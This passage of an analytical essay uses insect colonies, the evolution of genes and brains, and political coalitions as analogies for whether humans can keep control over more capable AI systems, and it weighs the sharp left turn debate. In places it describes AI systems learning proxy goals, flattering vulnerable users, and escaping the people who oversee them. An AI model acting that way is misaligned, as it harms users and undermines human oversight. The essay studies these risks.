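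The ratio that workers favour stops at 3:1 because the rarer sex has more offspring per individual. If the whole population invests three times as much in females as in males, each unit invested in males produces three times as many descendants as one invested in females. This exactly offsets the workers' closer relatedness to their sisters. When the queen mates *n* times, workers favour a ratio of (1 + 2/*n*):1. It drops to 2:1 with two matings and 1.2:1 with ten, so multiple mating brings the workers' preferred ratio closer to the queen's.

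This formula allows a good test of whether workers control the ratio, because the queen's preferred ratio does not depend on how often she mated. If workers do control it, colonies of the same species should produce relatively more females where the queen mated once. Hammond and Keller cite three ant species in which the differences between colonies do follow the workers' relatedness. (In the same species, relatedness does not explain who produces the males. The workers can evidently respond to differences in relatedness, but don't seem to do so when policing.) The review *Conflicts and alliances in insect families* concludes that workers frequently control how much a colony invests in each sex.

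Queens also have means of control, and whether they or the workers prevail depends on the species. Queens choose which eggs to fertilise, and a queen that lays few female eggs leaves the workers with little except males to raise. Workers can starve or destroy unwanted larvae, which once led most biologists to assume that workers would control the sex ratio. But Scientific American's *Fire Ant Queens Call the Shots in Battle of the Sexes* describes research showing that fire ant queens influence the ratio. In the ant *Formica selysi*, relatedness varies strongly between colonies, but workers do not adjust the sex ratio to match, and queens strongly influence the ratio through the eggs they lay.

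### Making and removing queens

Honeybee workers have much firmer control over which larvae become queens. A female larva's genes would usually do better if she became a queen. Ratnieks and Wenseleers present a model in which 56% of honeybee larvae would develop into queens if they could choose for themselves. The actual figure is about 0.01%. Workers raise future queens in special large cells and feed them a rich food called royal jelly, while larvae in ordinary cells get too little food to become queens.

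*Melipona* workers lack this control. Queens are no larger than workers, and both develop in identical sealed cells with the same provisions, so the workers can't use food to determine what a larva becomes. The model predicts that 20% of females should become queens, and up to 20% do, although a colony needs only one or two a year. The workers promptly kill the surplus, so they still decide which queen reigns, but only after the colony has used food and space to raise bees that do no work.

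Control over feeding can also be incomplete. In the stingless bee *Schwarziana quadripunctata*, about 0.6% of the females in worker-sized cells become miniature queens. There are so many of these cells that the miniatures make up 86% of the queens the colony produces. They can head colonies successfully, but less often than expected from their share of the queens produced.

Workers sometimes act against a reigning queen too. Bumblebee workers (*Bombus terrestris*) may kill their mother late in the season, which ends her attacks on their eggs. In experiments, workers produced more males the earlier the queen was gone. The queen also lays fewer eggs towards the end of the season, so workers lose less by killing her then. *Workers dominate male production in the neotropical bumblebee Bombus wilmattae* lists egg eating, attacks and killing the queen among the ways that *B. terrestris* queens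 and workers fight over reproduction.

In some ant colonies that begin with several queens, the queens rarely confront one another, and the way workers treat each queen predicts which one will lay all the eggs. Workers sometimes protect the incumbent instead. In the queenless ant *Dinoponera quadriceps*, one worker does the breeding, and if another tries to overthrow her, nestmates may end the challenge by pinning the challenger down with her legs spread.

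A queen therefore does not necessarily control a colony of sterile workers. In *Social regulation of reproduction*, Benvenuto and Lorenzi argue that biologists have too readily assumed control by a dominant breeder. They propose treating the uneven division of reproduction as a decision by both dominants and subordinates, in which subordinates also regulate themselves.

### What gives one side power

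Relatedness predicts what each side would gain, but not which side will win. Beekman, Komdeur and Ratnieks (2003), in *Reproductive conflicts in social animals*, define power as the ability to act in a conflict over reproduction. They argue that it depends partly on general principles, such as who has better information, and partly on details of a species' biology, such as whether it lays eggs or bears live young. In insect colonies, power seems to depend most on numbers, physical access and information.

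Colony size helps determine who can do the policing. A queen can police a small nest herself, and the *Polistes chinensis* queen eats up to 70% of her workers' eggs. A honeybee colony has too many cells for one queen to patrol, but thousands of workers can do it. However, Hammond and Keller found no significant relationship between colony size and the share of males that workers produced. One reason may be that workers take over the policing as colonies grow.

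Much of the difference between honeybees and *Melipona* arises because honeybee workers, unlike *Melipona* workers, can control a larva's food while it grows. Relatedness does not explain the difference, since a honeybee larva has more to gain by becoming a queen. Eggs in a shared nest are also easy to reach, whereas an unborn mammal is not. To suppress another female's breeding, a dominant meerkat has to attack the pregnant female herself and drive her from the group, which usually causes her to lose the litter.

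Physical access to the eggs is of little use to policing workers unless they can tell worker-laid eggs from queen-laid ones, and some rebel workers appear to exploit this. Workers of the Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, enter the colonies of another subspecies and lay eggs that escape policing, possibly because the eggs chemically resemble a queen's. Ågren and colleagues report that worker lineages with this ability can cause whole colonies to collapse and have devastated beekeepers' hives. Policing workers may fail even when they far outnumber the rebels, because they can't tell which eggs to eat. Workers have a similar problem when they adjust the colony's sex ratio. They apparently can't tell which of the queen's eggs are male, so they kill males as larvae, after the colony has already fed them.

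Workers can also fail to identify which eggs to remove because they police by a general rule. Workers of the Asian honeybees *Apis florea* and *Apis cerana* lay eggs in unrelated colonies that have lost their queen. The residents of these colonies have stopped policing so that they can raise a last batch of sons, and they tolerate the intruders' eggs too.

### The queen is one member of the colony

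When workers bias the sex ratio or kill the queen, many members of a group are restraining one privileged member, which is different from weak parts controlling a powerful whole. The queen lays most of the eggs, but she is still one member of the colony, and she depends on the workers for food and for the care of her young.

If anything in the hive is a higher-level agent, it is the colony. Workers strongly influence what it does because their activity makes up most of its behaviour. If they stopped, a honeybee colony would have no other way to forage or defend itself. Workers therefore constrain the colony far more than a liver cell constrains the body or a mitochondrion constrains its cell, but this constraint exists because the colony can't act without them.

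Workers do reasonably well under this arrangement, though less well than the cells of a body. The University of Sussex's *Conflict resolution*, a page from Ratnieks's research group, describes workers as somewhat oppressed but not enslaved, since they pass on genes by raising brothers and sisters. This partly serves their interests even if they never lay an egg.

How the comparison applies to AI depends on who builds, runs and inspects the AI systems. People who do this work by hand are somewhat like honeybee workers, with the advantages of numbers, access and usable information. If AI systems came to do most of the work, including checking other AI systems, people might be more like the queen. Her safety depends partly on the workers' genetic stake in her offspring, and bumblebee workers may kill their queen when that stake declines. An AI system has no such stake in the people it works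 for unless its designers manage to give it an equivalent.

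## Genes and brains: a slow designer and a fast agent

Among the biological comparisons for AI, genes and the brains they build have the widest gap in ability. A gene cannot see, learn or plan, and natural selection changes how common it is only from one generation to the next, while a brain can recognise a new danger and act on it within a second. A honeybee queen and her workers, by contrast, have broadly similar abilities, so their conflicts depend mainly on numbers, access and information.

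The relationship between genes and brains is not a transition in individuality. Genes build the brain, but it consists of cells, and genes never lived independently before becoming part of one. Brains also leave no descendants, since each new brain develops from the genes in an egg and a sperm. Genes therefore become rarer if the brains they build make an animal less likely to reproduce, and this is the main way genes constrain what brains do.

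Genes can't specify a brain in detail. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or about 86 trillion in total. One set of human chromosomes has about three billion letters of DNA, so there are nearly 30,000 connections for every letter. But genes can build a brain that learns, and they can fix in advance some of what it treats as good or bad.

### How genes influence a learner they cannot instruct

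An animal that learns from reward repeats actions that led to a reward signal and avoids those that led to a punishment signal. These signals come from circuits in the animal's own brain, not from the outside world. The circuits have to classify eating a berry as good and being bitten as bad, and the animal inherits their basic plan.

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this arrangement with creatures in a simple virtual world of food, obstacles and predators. Each creature had two neural networks. An action network used what the creature saw to choose its movements, and an evaluation network used the same information to score how well things were going. Genes set the evaluation network, which stayed fixed throughout the creature's life. They also set the starting state of the action network, which learning then adjusted towards behaviour that scored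 well.

Most of the evaluation networks in the first generations were bad. Some rewarded running at predators, and learning made those creatures better at it. Over many generations, selection removed such networks and kept the ones that scored food and safety highly, so that learning quickly produced useful behaviour.

The better a creature learns, the more its survival depends on the evaluation network it inherits. Suppose a creature meets 20 predators in its life and has a 10% chance of dying each time it approaches one. If it approaches half of them, it has a 36% chance of surviving all 20 meetings. If it learns from a good evaluation network to approach only 5% of them, its chance rises to 90%. If it learns from a faulty one to approach 95%, its chance drops to 14%.

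Real reward circuits often respond to simple cues. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's reward systems, gives the example of a mouse. Part of its midbrain detects an expanding dark shape overhead, such as a diving hawk, and makes the mouse run. The mouse's genes don't have to encode the concept of a hawk for this to work.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives squirrels as a similar example. They have an urge to hoard nuts but may not know that winter is coming. A few studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover more than 70% of the nuts they hide. Beavers plug holes where they hear running water, but they ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent. The sound is a proxy, a signal that normally accompanies what matters, in this case a leak.

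### Many narrow drives

In 2023 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed the relation between genes and brains as a model for the relation between people and AI systems much more capable than people. His central observation is that evolution gave animals many narrow drives, such as to eat, avoid predators, mate and care for young, but hardly ever the single goal of spreading their genes.

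One reason is that information about reproductive success arrives too late for an animal to learn from it. An animal may wait months or years to find out whether it chose a good mate, and many invertebrates die before they see their offspring. The harm from mating with close relatives also appears in later generations, but selection can still favour an inherited aversion to such matings, because the genes of animals without it become rarer. Miller adds that a single all-purpose goal would be easier for other animals to manipulate, and easier for the animal itself to satisfy in some useless way. When narrow drives conflict, as when a hungry gazelle sees lions near the grass, the animal usually acts on the stronger one.

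Miller finds some encouragement in the evolution of brains. Over about 540 million years, genes in millions of species have built brains that mostly lead their owners to survive and reproduce, although genes understand nothing about what brains do. A designer can therefore successfully shape an agent much more capable than itself. Miller suggests that AI developers should likewise treat safety as many separate problems, such as resisting hackers or caring properly for a child, instead of looking for one master goal.

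Miller cautions that living animals are the survivors. Enormous numbers of animals with badly set reward circuits died, and people will not have nearly as many attempts with AI. Byrnes replied that these failures are little evidence of how hard the problem would be for an engineer, because evolution solves every problem, easy or hard, by a huge amount of trial and error. Many species also die out because their climate or habitat changes, which need not involve a fault in their reward circuits. Miller's point is a sound reason not to infer a success rate from living species, but it doesn't show that the rate was low.

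The encouraging lesson is limited because selection almost never corrects a brain during its life. Selection does not save a moth that circles a lamp until it dies, though moths less attracted to lamps may leave more offspring. Genes constrain brains over many generations, which works well only if the world changes slowly enough for selection to keep up.

### Sugar, contraception and the sharp left turn

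Human brains let people change their surroundings much faster than natural selection could respond. Yudkowsky and Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, treat the results as a warning. Their simplest example is sugar. People evolved a liking for sweetness, which once led them to nutritious food, because evolution could attach pleasure to a taste more easily than to a concept such as nutrition. Now the tastiest foods are often unhealthy. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) gives the extreme case of sucralose, a sweetener that satisfies the taste but supplies no energy. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said more generally that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them became large once technology improved.

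Contraception is the example closest to reproduction itself. People have sex because they enjoy it, and for most of history this produced children. Once they could have sex without having children, many did. In 2022 Soares gave the name "sharp left turn" to the corresponding fear about AI, which is that at some point a system's abilities will begin to carry over to many new kinds of problem while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. Yudkowsky argues that people's drives diverged from genetic success late, when technology advanced in a burst that was very fast by evolutionary standards, rather than as soon as farming began.

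*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) separates two claims that people often conflate. The more modest claim is that people do not try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well their genes spread through their own children and through relatives they help. Soares asks whether you would give up your enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanism that gave your genes the same benefit more efficiently, or stop loving your children if they replaced their DNA with silicon. Hardly anyone would do either, so the claim seems right.

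The stronger claim, which Soares regards as more open to argument, is that the future would go badly if an AI's goals included human good only in the way that human goals include genetic fitness. A small mismatch may do little harm while an AI has limited options, but Soares expects it to grow when the system pursues its goals very hard. Human behaviour shows that drives and fitness can separate, but it can't establish Soares's prediction by itself, because the damage also depends on how much power the AI has and whether anything limits it.

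Yudkowsky and Soares also point to a mismatch in AI systems. Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to produce better-rated answers. "Do what helps the user" and "do what makes the user approve" fit most of the training data equally well, and some models have learned to flatter people, even users at risk of psychosis. Because this evidence comes from AI training, it is better evidence about AI than facts about sugar are. It shows that training can instil a proxy goal, but not that a more capable system would pursue one with disastrous results.

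### Eight billion people

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, instead considers humans a great success. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. He argues that if the human brain were an example of a designer losing control with terrible results, we should see extinction or something near it.

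On this view, it matters little that people can now have sex without having children, because reproduction does not depend on one drive. People also want children, love the ones they have, and care about family lines. Any of these drives may fail in many individuals without endangering the species. If they all began to fail too often, people who consciously wanted many descendants would have more than others did, and the genes behind that wish would spread.

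Cannell adds that if intelligence often led brains to abandon reproduction, we might expect to find the ruins of earlier civilisations, built by clever dinosaurs or elephants that then died out. Nobody has found any. The argument is weak because there is also no sign that any other species got that far, and one surviving species isn't enough to estimate how often highly capable species survive. Cannell also admits that if our own ancestors had died out, there would be no people to discuss the matter.

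The large human population may also be a side effect. People worked to get enough food and keep their children alive, as almost any agent would whatever else it wanted, and the population grew as a result. Its size therefore shows that human goals have been compatible with the spread of human genes so far, but is weaker evidence that the two will stay compatible.

### Total copies or a larger share

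Some readers objected that Cannell was using the wrong measure. They argued that natural selection increases a gene's share of the gene pool, and that this can happen while the total number of copies falls. One described a gene that slightly helps its carriers, but each copy of which does a little harm to everyone in the species. In the table below, carriers of such a gene always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but everyone has fewer offspring as the gene becomes more common.

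| Share of the population with the gene | Offspring per non-carrier | Offspring per carrier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Everyone | – | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The gene spreads at every stage because its carriers always do better than non-carriers. It turns a population growing by 20% per generation into one shrinking by 12%. A gene with the opposite effects, slightly bad for its carriers and good for everyone, would disappear. This is the same conflict as between defectors and cooperators in two groups, except that here there is only one group, so selection between groups can't help the cooperators.

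Cannell replies that species and local populations also compete, so those with too many self-destructive genes die out. That can happen, but there is no other human species to take over if such a gene spread through ours. Cannell's better reply is that the choice of measure hardly affects the main point. An AI that drives people extinct scores zero by human standards, whereas humans have not brought their genes anywhere near zero by any sensible count.

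The objection nevertheless changes what counts as evidence. The shares of all the versions of a gene add up to 100% whether there are eight thousand people or eight billion, so population size does not measure success in this sense. The relevant evidence is whether individuals take the opportunities they have to reproduce, and most don't. A man who donated sperm as widely as clinics allowed could have many more children than he could raise, at little expense, yet few men try. Soares and Yudkowsky are therefore right that human brains do not pursue what selection favours, if success is measured by relative frequency. Cannell is right about the past if it is measured by total copies.

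### What birth rates show

Recent birth rates are some evidence against Cannell's case. Ritchie (2026) reports in *Which countries have fertility rates above the replacement level* that the world average fell from almost five children per woman in 1950 to 2.2. A rich country needs about 2.1 to replace its population without immigration. Geruso and Spears (2026) state in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below two.

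The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick concluded in August 2026 that humanity's fertility rate is probably already below replacement. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, explains that they put the global replacement rate at about 2.20 children per woman because more children die young in poor countries. They expect the population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, while the United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Singapore's fertility rate was a record low of 0.87 in 2025, and its government has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in the 2026 financial year.

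Suppose the world settled at 1.6 children per woman, below the replacement rate of 2.1. Each generation would be about 24% smaller than the last. After ten generations, or roughly 300 years, nine billion people would have become about 600 million. By Cannell's measure, that would still be more than 700 times the success of a typical great ape species. So low birth rates can't refute the claim of success for a very long time. But a rate that stayed below replacement forever would end in extinction, which is failure by Cannell's standard.

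Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that evolution gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and doubts that contraception changed how it works. People limited their families long before modern methods, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers, for whom children are more of a burden, have had smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Families may be smaller today because modern life resembles foraging more than farming.

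That is a plausible account of motives, but it explains less about the outcome, because a forager population that kept having too few children to replace itself would have died out. In a discussion of the essay, Sotala accepted that falling birth rates could look like a larger change, but gave more weight to the fact that most people still want children. Fertility has also been low for only a short time.

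### Could selection catch up with culture?

Cannell's argument depends partly on selection correcting the problem. People who want large families contribute more to the next generation, so if the desire is partly genetic, it should become more common. The effect could be quite strong. If 25 out of 100 women have no children, 25 have one, 25 have two, 15 have three and 10 have four, they have 160 children, an average of 1.6 each. But the average child comes from a family with 2.6 children, because large families contain more of the children.

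Suppose, for illustration, that children inherit a tenth of this one-child difference through their genes. If nothing else changed, the average would rise from 1.6 children per woman to 1.7 in the next generation, and would reach 2.1 after five generations, or about 150 years. If they inherited a third of the difference, it would take less than two generations. The time needed depends heavily on how much of the variation in family size is genetic in modern conditions.

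Culture has changed much faster than the slower of these rates. The fall from almost five children to 2.2 took about 75 years, or two and a half generations, so it averaged more than one child per generation. Culture can also change which genes selection favours. Before contraception, a strong desire for sex probably led to more children, but with contraception, a strong desire for children matters more. If customs change again, genes that produce large families today may no longer do so.

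One reader of Cannell's essay expected places and communities with high birth rates to replace the rest. Another replied that such groups differ mainly in culture, and that their members can adopt the habits of everyone around them. The newest figures support the second view for now. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) quotes Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's finding that birth rates have dropped most outside the rich countries and among women with little money or schooling, where earlier projections had expected them to hold up. Of the trends they estimated for 236 countries, 219 were downward and none was levelling off.

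Geruso and Spears find no recovery in places where women's lifetime number of births has fallen low. Incentives can raise births in a given year without much changing how many children women have in total. This record covers too few generations to rule out a slow genetic response hidden by a larger, culturally driven decline in births. But if selection is correcting the mismatch, it has not yet done so fast enough to outweigh culture.

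### Does AI training resemble evolution?

Even if humans did escape their genes' control, AI systems might not repeat the pattern. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) argues that humans' rapid gain in capabilities had a cause that AI development lacks. An animal learns throughout its life, but most of what it learns is lost when it dies, and its species changes genetically only slightly each generation. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting each generation pass on some of its knowledge.

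Pope, an AI researcher, estimates how much that mattered. If a brain makes two small learning updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn outlasts them, culture still advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The figures are rough, and they treat one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, but the gap is so large that even considerable error would not close it.

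Developers do not train AI that way. To copy evolution, they would have to build a learner whose rewards did not include human values, give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the process that designed it, and let it run without supervision. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this. Fast progress could still come from AI systems that do AI research or gather their own training data. Pope expects this progress to be less abrupt than the human leap, and existing safety methods to keep working through most of it.

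Pope also rejects the comparison between ancestral and modern people, because each person learns from scratch in their own surroundings. He therefore treats the two as separate training runs, whose different behaviour doesn't show a trained system going wrong in new conditions. This is correct about individuals, but the inherited reward circuits evolved in one environment and now operate in another, which is the mismatch Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind. Whether this mismatch is a good analogy for AI depends on whether one compares AI training to evolution or to a single lifetime of learning.

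Kulveit replied that Pope is too confident about this history. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned, such as teaching, imitation and chemical signals. In two areas of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which should make imitation easier. If passing on more knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals with these abilities had not already evolved to do more of it.

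Kulveit suggests that the decisive change may have been the start of cultural evolution, when ideas began to spread to more than one new brain each on average. They could then outlive any person and improve over time. In a toy example, reciting one particular string of 128 bits gives a person 50% more offspring. The change would come suddenly when somebody stumbled on the string, even if people had long been able to memorise it. Nobody knows how far real history resembled this example, so it can't rule out sudden jumps in AI.

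A reader objected that speech carries far more than the channels Kulveit listed, and that imitation doesn't explain why something works. That seems fair, and it restores part of Pope's account. Kulveit's reply weakens the certainty of Pope's argument more than its conclusion, and Kulveit shares Pope's doubts about drawing strong lessons from human evolution. Kulveit also suggests why humans are unusual. Kulveit thinks evolution kept brains mostly aligned with genes in every other species. Ideas spread by being learned, whether or not they increase the number of children people have, so human behaviour now depends on something that evolves separately from genes and much faster.

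Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews both sides and replaces evolution with an imaginary designer called Ev. Ev carefully designs the innate drives and learning ability of early humans, leaves them alone for 100,000 years, and returns to find condoms, video games and rockets. Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on what Ev wanted, but would certainly be surprised. Byrnes expects AI developers to be similarly surprised when systems can keep producing new ideas, judging them and building on the good ones, because each discovery gives the systems options that nobody considered during training.

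The optimists' main reply is that it is usually easier to know what you want than how to get it. Someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still firmly oppose one. If a system learns such preferences, they may guide it even in tasks well beyond its users' skill. Byrnes accepts this for a system that is robustly motivated to obey, but asks whether the motivation would survive repeated changes in how the system understands the world. In January 2025, Byrnes thought that existing systems still relied on people for most open-ended discovery. That description quickly became outdated, but the argument was always about systems that could make such discoveries alone.

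Byrnes grants that supervision is a large difference, because Ev was absent and people can be present. Byrnes still leans towards pessimism, and expects that people will not stay involved in every step once systems can work well without them.

### What counts as the genes' interest

Research could settle parts of this dispute. It could show whether family size is heritable enough to recover within a few centuries, and whether human culture took off because people could pass on more knowledge or because of particular discoveries. It could also show whether training leaves an AI system with motives that last when its options change. Experiments on AI can test this more directly than studies of human history can.

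No measurement can settle what the genes' interest is. Biologists can usually define it as the number of copies that reach later generations, which works well for a gene competing with its rivals in a fly. The definition works less well for a whole species with new technology, because it can be extended in different ways that give different answers.

| What counts as success for the genes | How humans are doing | What lasting low fertility would change |
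|---|---|---|
| More copies in total | Extremely well so far | Success shrinks slowly, and ends if people die out |
| A larger share than rival genes | No answer for humanity as a whole; most individuals do less than they could | Nothing by itself, since only differences between people matter |
| Behaviour that still follows the evolved drives | Fairly well | Little, if people still want and love children |
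| Lasting a long time in some form | Well so far | It depends on whether people, or whatever replaces them, survive |

Sotala thinks evolution selected for the drives, and compares selection to a breeder who wants pale moths. If 90% of the gene copies for paleness end up in moths chosen for breeding, and only 65% of the copies for darkness do, the ratio measures how strongly the breeder favours paleness, but the breeder is selecting for pale moths, not for a high ratio. The blogger dynomight considers a similar idea in *Indirect lessons from human alignment* and rejects it. People feel good when someone attractive laughs at their jokes, but the genes behind a gift for making people laugh would not spread if that gift never led to children. On dynomight's view, evolution never selected for a drive apart from its effect on reproduction.

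The same motive can also lead to very different actions. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but eventually people eradicated smallpox. In the discussion of Sotala's essay, a critic cited this as a case of an old drive, such as curiosity or fear of death, suddenly producing behaviour that evolution never tested. Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the motive and might have cheered. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether such behaviour amounts to a sharp left turn.

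The last row of the table comes from Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023). Grace, an AI researcher, proposes that selection in its broadest sense favours whatever continues to exist, and that humans may do extremely well at this if they spread to other stars. Critics replied that selection within a species rewards relative success, even when it drives the group to extinction. One also pointed out that survival is useful for almost any goal, so it is unsurprising that people pursue it. It would be harder to make an AI pursue something it didn't already need for its own goals.

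If people someday replaced their DNA with another material, nothing in the history of selection would determine whether this counted as success or failure for their genes. Soares finds no comfort in this vagueness, because people would hardly change their plans even if evolution could protest, and a powerful AI might be just as indifferent to unclear human wishes. For someone designing such a system, though, the practical difference is that people can object to an outcome before it happens and try to change the system that would cause it. Genes can't do this, because selection acts only after some of their carriers have left more descendants than others.

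## People in states: rulers who need their subjects

Citizens, unlike genes, can plan together against a ruler, and a state is much stronger than any one citizen. Political history is therefore the most direct evidence on whether weak parts can deliberately restrain a strong whole. How well the biological cases apply to states depends partly on whether a person is part of a society in the way a cell is part of a body.

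### Is a society a new individual?

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality, driven by culture and technology. In earlier transitions, the parts became more numerous, more specialised, and less able to survive and reproduce apart from the whole, and Carmel tracks the same three changes in human society. The largest society grew from hundreds of people in forager tribes to over a billion in China by 1982. Foragers had two to four roles, the Mesopotamian city of Uruk had more than ten occupations over 5,000 years ago, and a current US government list has 5,412. Carmel argues that since the first city-states, hardly any small group has had all the skills needed to start again in complete isolation.

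The growth in size is weaker evidence than it looks. Carmel records only each new maximum and leaves out the collapses in between, so the series can never go down. Carmel also admits two large differences from the biological cases. No human society has a separate breeding caste, although animal colonies develop one with only hundreds of members, and a person can belong to several overlapping groups at once.

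McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, thinks these overlapping memberships are a serious problem for the idea that societies are becoming individuals. Someone may belong to a family, a tennis club and a county school board, each with different members, so it is hard to find a bounded unit for selection to act on. Complex adaptations also come from units that reproduce, with many variants tried at once, whereas societies mostly just persist or grow. Human specialisation is usually reversible, since a fireman can become a piano player, while a liver cell never becomes a nerve cell. People have also not lost parts as body cells have, and a person could in principle survive alone in the wild. McShea calls these judgements impressionistic and leaves open that societies might become individuals by some other route.

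The hardest objection to answer seems to be that societies do not reproduce. Rainey notes that a beehive leaves offspring hives that resemble it, while one society replacing another is more like grey squirrels replacing red ones in Britain. Rainey imagines laws that would confine people to groups, forbid migration, and split the successful groups in two. Selection could then act on the groups, but only while some outside authority kept enforcing the laws. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, adds that people's dependence on a society does not make the society able to reproduce. Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023), who edited the collection containing the first three of these papers, themselves describe the field as largely speculative in *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*.

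A state can still be a higher-level agent, but its citizens have kept abilities that cells lost. They can change jobs, leave, and form groups that cut across the ruler's hierarchy. Carmel predicts that society's control over its members will increase as the transition proceeds, and that society will win more disputes with individuals. Nejad Kourki doubts this is inevitable, citing evidence that some of the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, organised themselves with much less control from the top.

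### Coalitions against would-be rulers

Many small societies have no chief who can give orders. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1993 that people in these societies want power as much as people elsewhere, but that the rest join together to stop anyone who tries to take it. He called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the group dominates its potential leaders. In accounts of 48 small societies, he found methods ranging from criticism and ridicule to disobedience, desertion, expulsion and killing.

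The anthropologist Richard Lee recorded an extreme case among the !Kung of southern Africa. After a man called /Twi killed three people, the others ambushed him in daylight and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. When he was dead, men and women stabbed the body with spears, so they all shared responsibility and his relatives had no single killer to blame.

Coalitions like this work partly because people are close to equal in strength. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or joining with others. Even a strong bully can be attacked while asleep or killed with a poisoned arrow. But the method has limits even among people, and Carmel mentions larger, partly settled forager societies that were not egalitarian, particularly in places with plenty of food.

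Each member of a coalition is also tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose a bully takes one unit of food a week from each of 20 people, and the effort and danger of removing him are equivalent to losing 12 units. Nobody would do it alone. If all 20 share the burden equally, each loses the equivalent of 0.6 units and is better off within a week. But someone who stays at home while the other 19 act loses nothing and gains just as much. In a band of a few dozen, everyone knows who stayed at home and can punish them. In a city of 40,000, such as Uruk, most people are strangers, and societies of that size usually leave enforcement to specialists.

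### Enforcers who police one another

Enforcers strong enough to protect people from cheats are also strong enough to rob them. *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* (Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer, 2023) uses a model to test whether enforcers can keep one another honest when their clients can't punish them.

The model has a population of producers and enforcers. In each round, producers meet in pairs, and each can give up an amount *c* to give the other a larger benefit *b*. An enforcer then taxes both producers a fraction τ of what they have and may punish either of them. A punished producer loses *p*. Finally, the enforcers meet in pairs, and each can attack the other to seize tax revenue. An enforcer who is attacked loses *l*.

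Enforcers who pay a cost *f* for information can follow a reputation rule that requires them to punish every client who cheats and no client who cooperates, and allows them to attack another enforcer only if that one is in bad standing. Anyone who breaks the rule goes into bad standing for a fixed number of rounds and can expect attacks in each of them. An enforcer therefore punishes cheats to avoid being attacked by other enforcers, even when ignoring the cheats would leave the enforcer better off in that round.

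Producers will cooperate if *p* > (1 − τ)*c*, that is, if the punishment exceeds what they would save after tax by cheating. Enforcers will follow the rule if *l* is more than twice both *f* and the cost of punishing one client, as long as they expect to keep meeting and bad standing lasts long enough. But there is always a second stable outcome, in which enforcers never punish cheats and always attack one another.

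Mohlin and colleagues' main example has *b* = 4, *c* = 1, τ = 0.3, *f* = 0.3 and *l* = 5, and a producer makes 2 without help. If the enforcer loses nothing by punishing a client, their formulas give the results in the first two columns below.

| | Enforcers follow the rule | Enforcers only tax and fight | No enforcers, and producers cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcers' share of the population | 28% | 9% | 0% |
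| Average income of a producer | 3.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Average income of an enforcer | 3.5 | 1.4 | – |

Producers are much better off with good enforcers than with none, despite the tax and the large number of enforcers, but bad enforcers leave them worse off than having none. Producers and enforcers have equal incomes because people in the model switch roles until neither role pays better.

In an idealised case with no mistakes and very long-lasting relationships, it takes few good enforcers to reach the better outcome. If a share *x* of enforcers follow the rule, each of them spends *f* on information but avoids attacks from the others who follow it, which saves *xl*. Following the rule is therefore worthwhile when *x* > *f*/*l*, which is 6% in this example. In simulations with less favourable values, for which the same formula gives a threshold of 10%, cheating still prevailed.

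Mutual policing can also protect only the enforcers. Mohlin and colleagues tested a parochial rule, under which enforcers must treat one another properly but may ignore what happens to clients. When this was the only reputation rule available, most producers cheated, and most enforcers kept the peace among themselves and went on collecting taxes. When it competed with the non-parochial rule, the non-parochial rule won under the favourable values, and results were mixed under the less favourable ones.

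Mohlin and colleagues give the Sicilian mafia as an example of enforcers who discipline one another. A cattle breeder in Palermo explained that he and his butcher each expected the other to cheat, so both paid a man called Peppe a percentage to guarantee the deal. From the 1950s to the 1980s, a commission of mafia families required members to get permission before killing anyone, although the families went to war in 1961 and again in 1981. Well-disciplined enforcers can still extort a great deal from the people they protect.

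The model fixes the tax rate in advance, so nothing in it limits how much enforcers take. Enforcers do have a reason to want honest producers, because each producer yields 1.5 in tax if producers cooperate and only 0.6 if they cheat. The model also lets a badly treated producer become an enforcer. This is roughly true of people, who can join the police, but they could not become AI systems that policed them.

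### Taxes, soldiers and consent

People have sometimes limited what rulers take by refusing to pay until they got something in return. Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for eleven years from 1629, raising what money he could without its consent. A war with the Scots then cost more than he could raise this way, so in 1640 he had to recall Parliament. Its members wanted their grievances dealt with before they would vote him any taxes.

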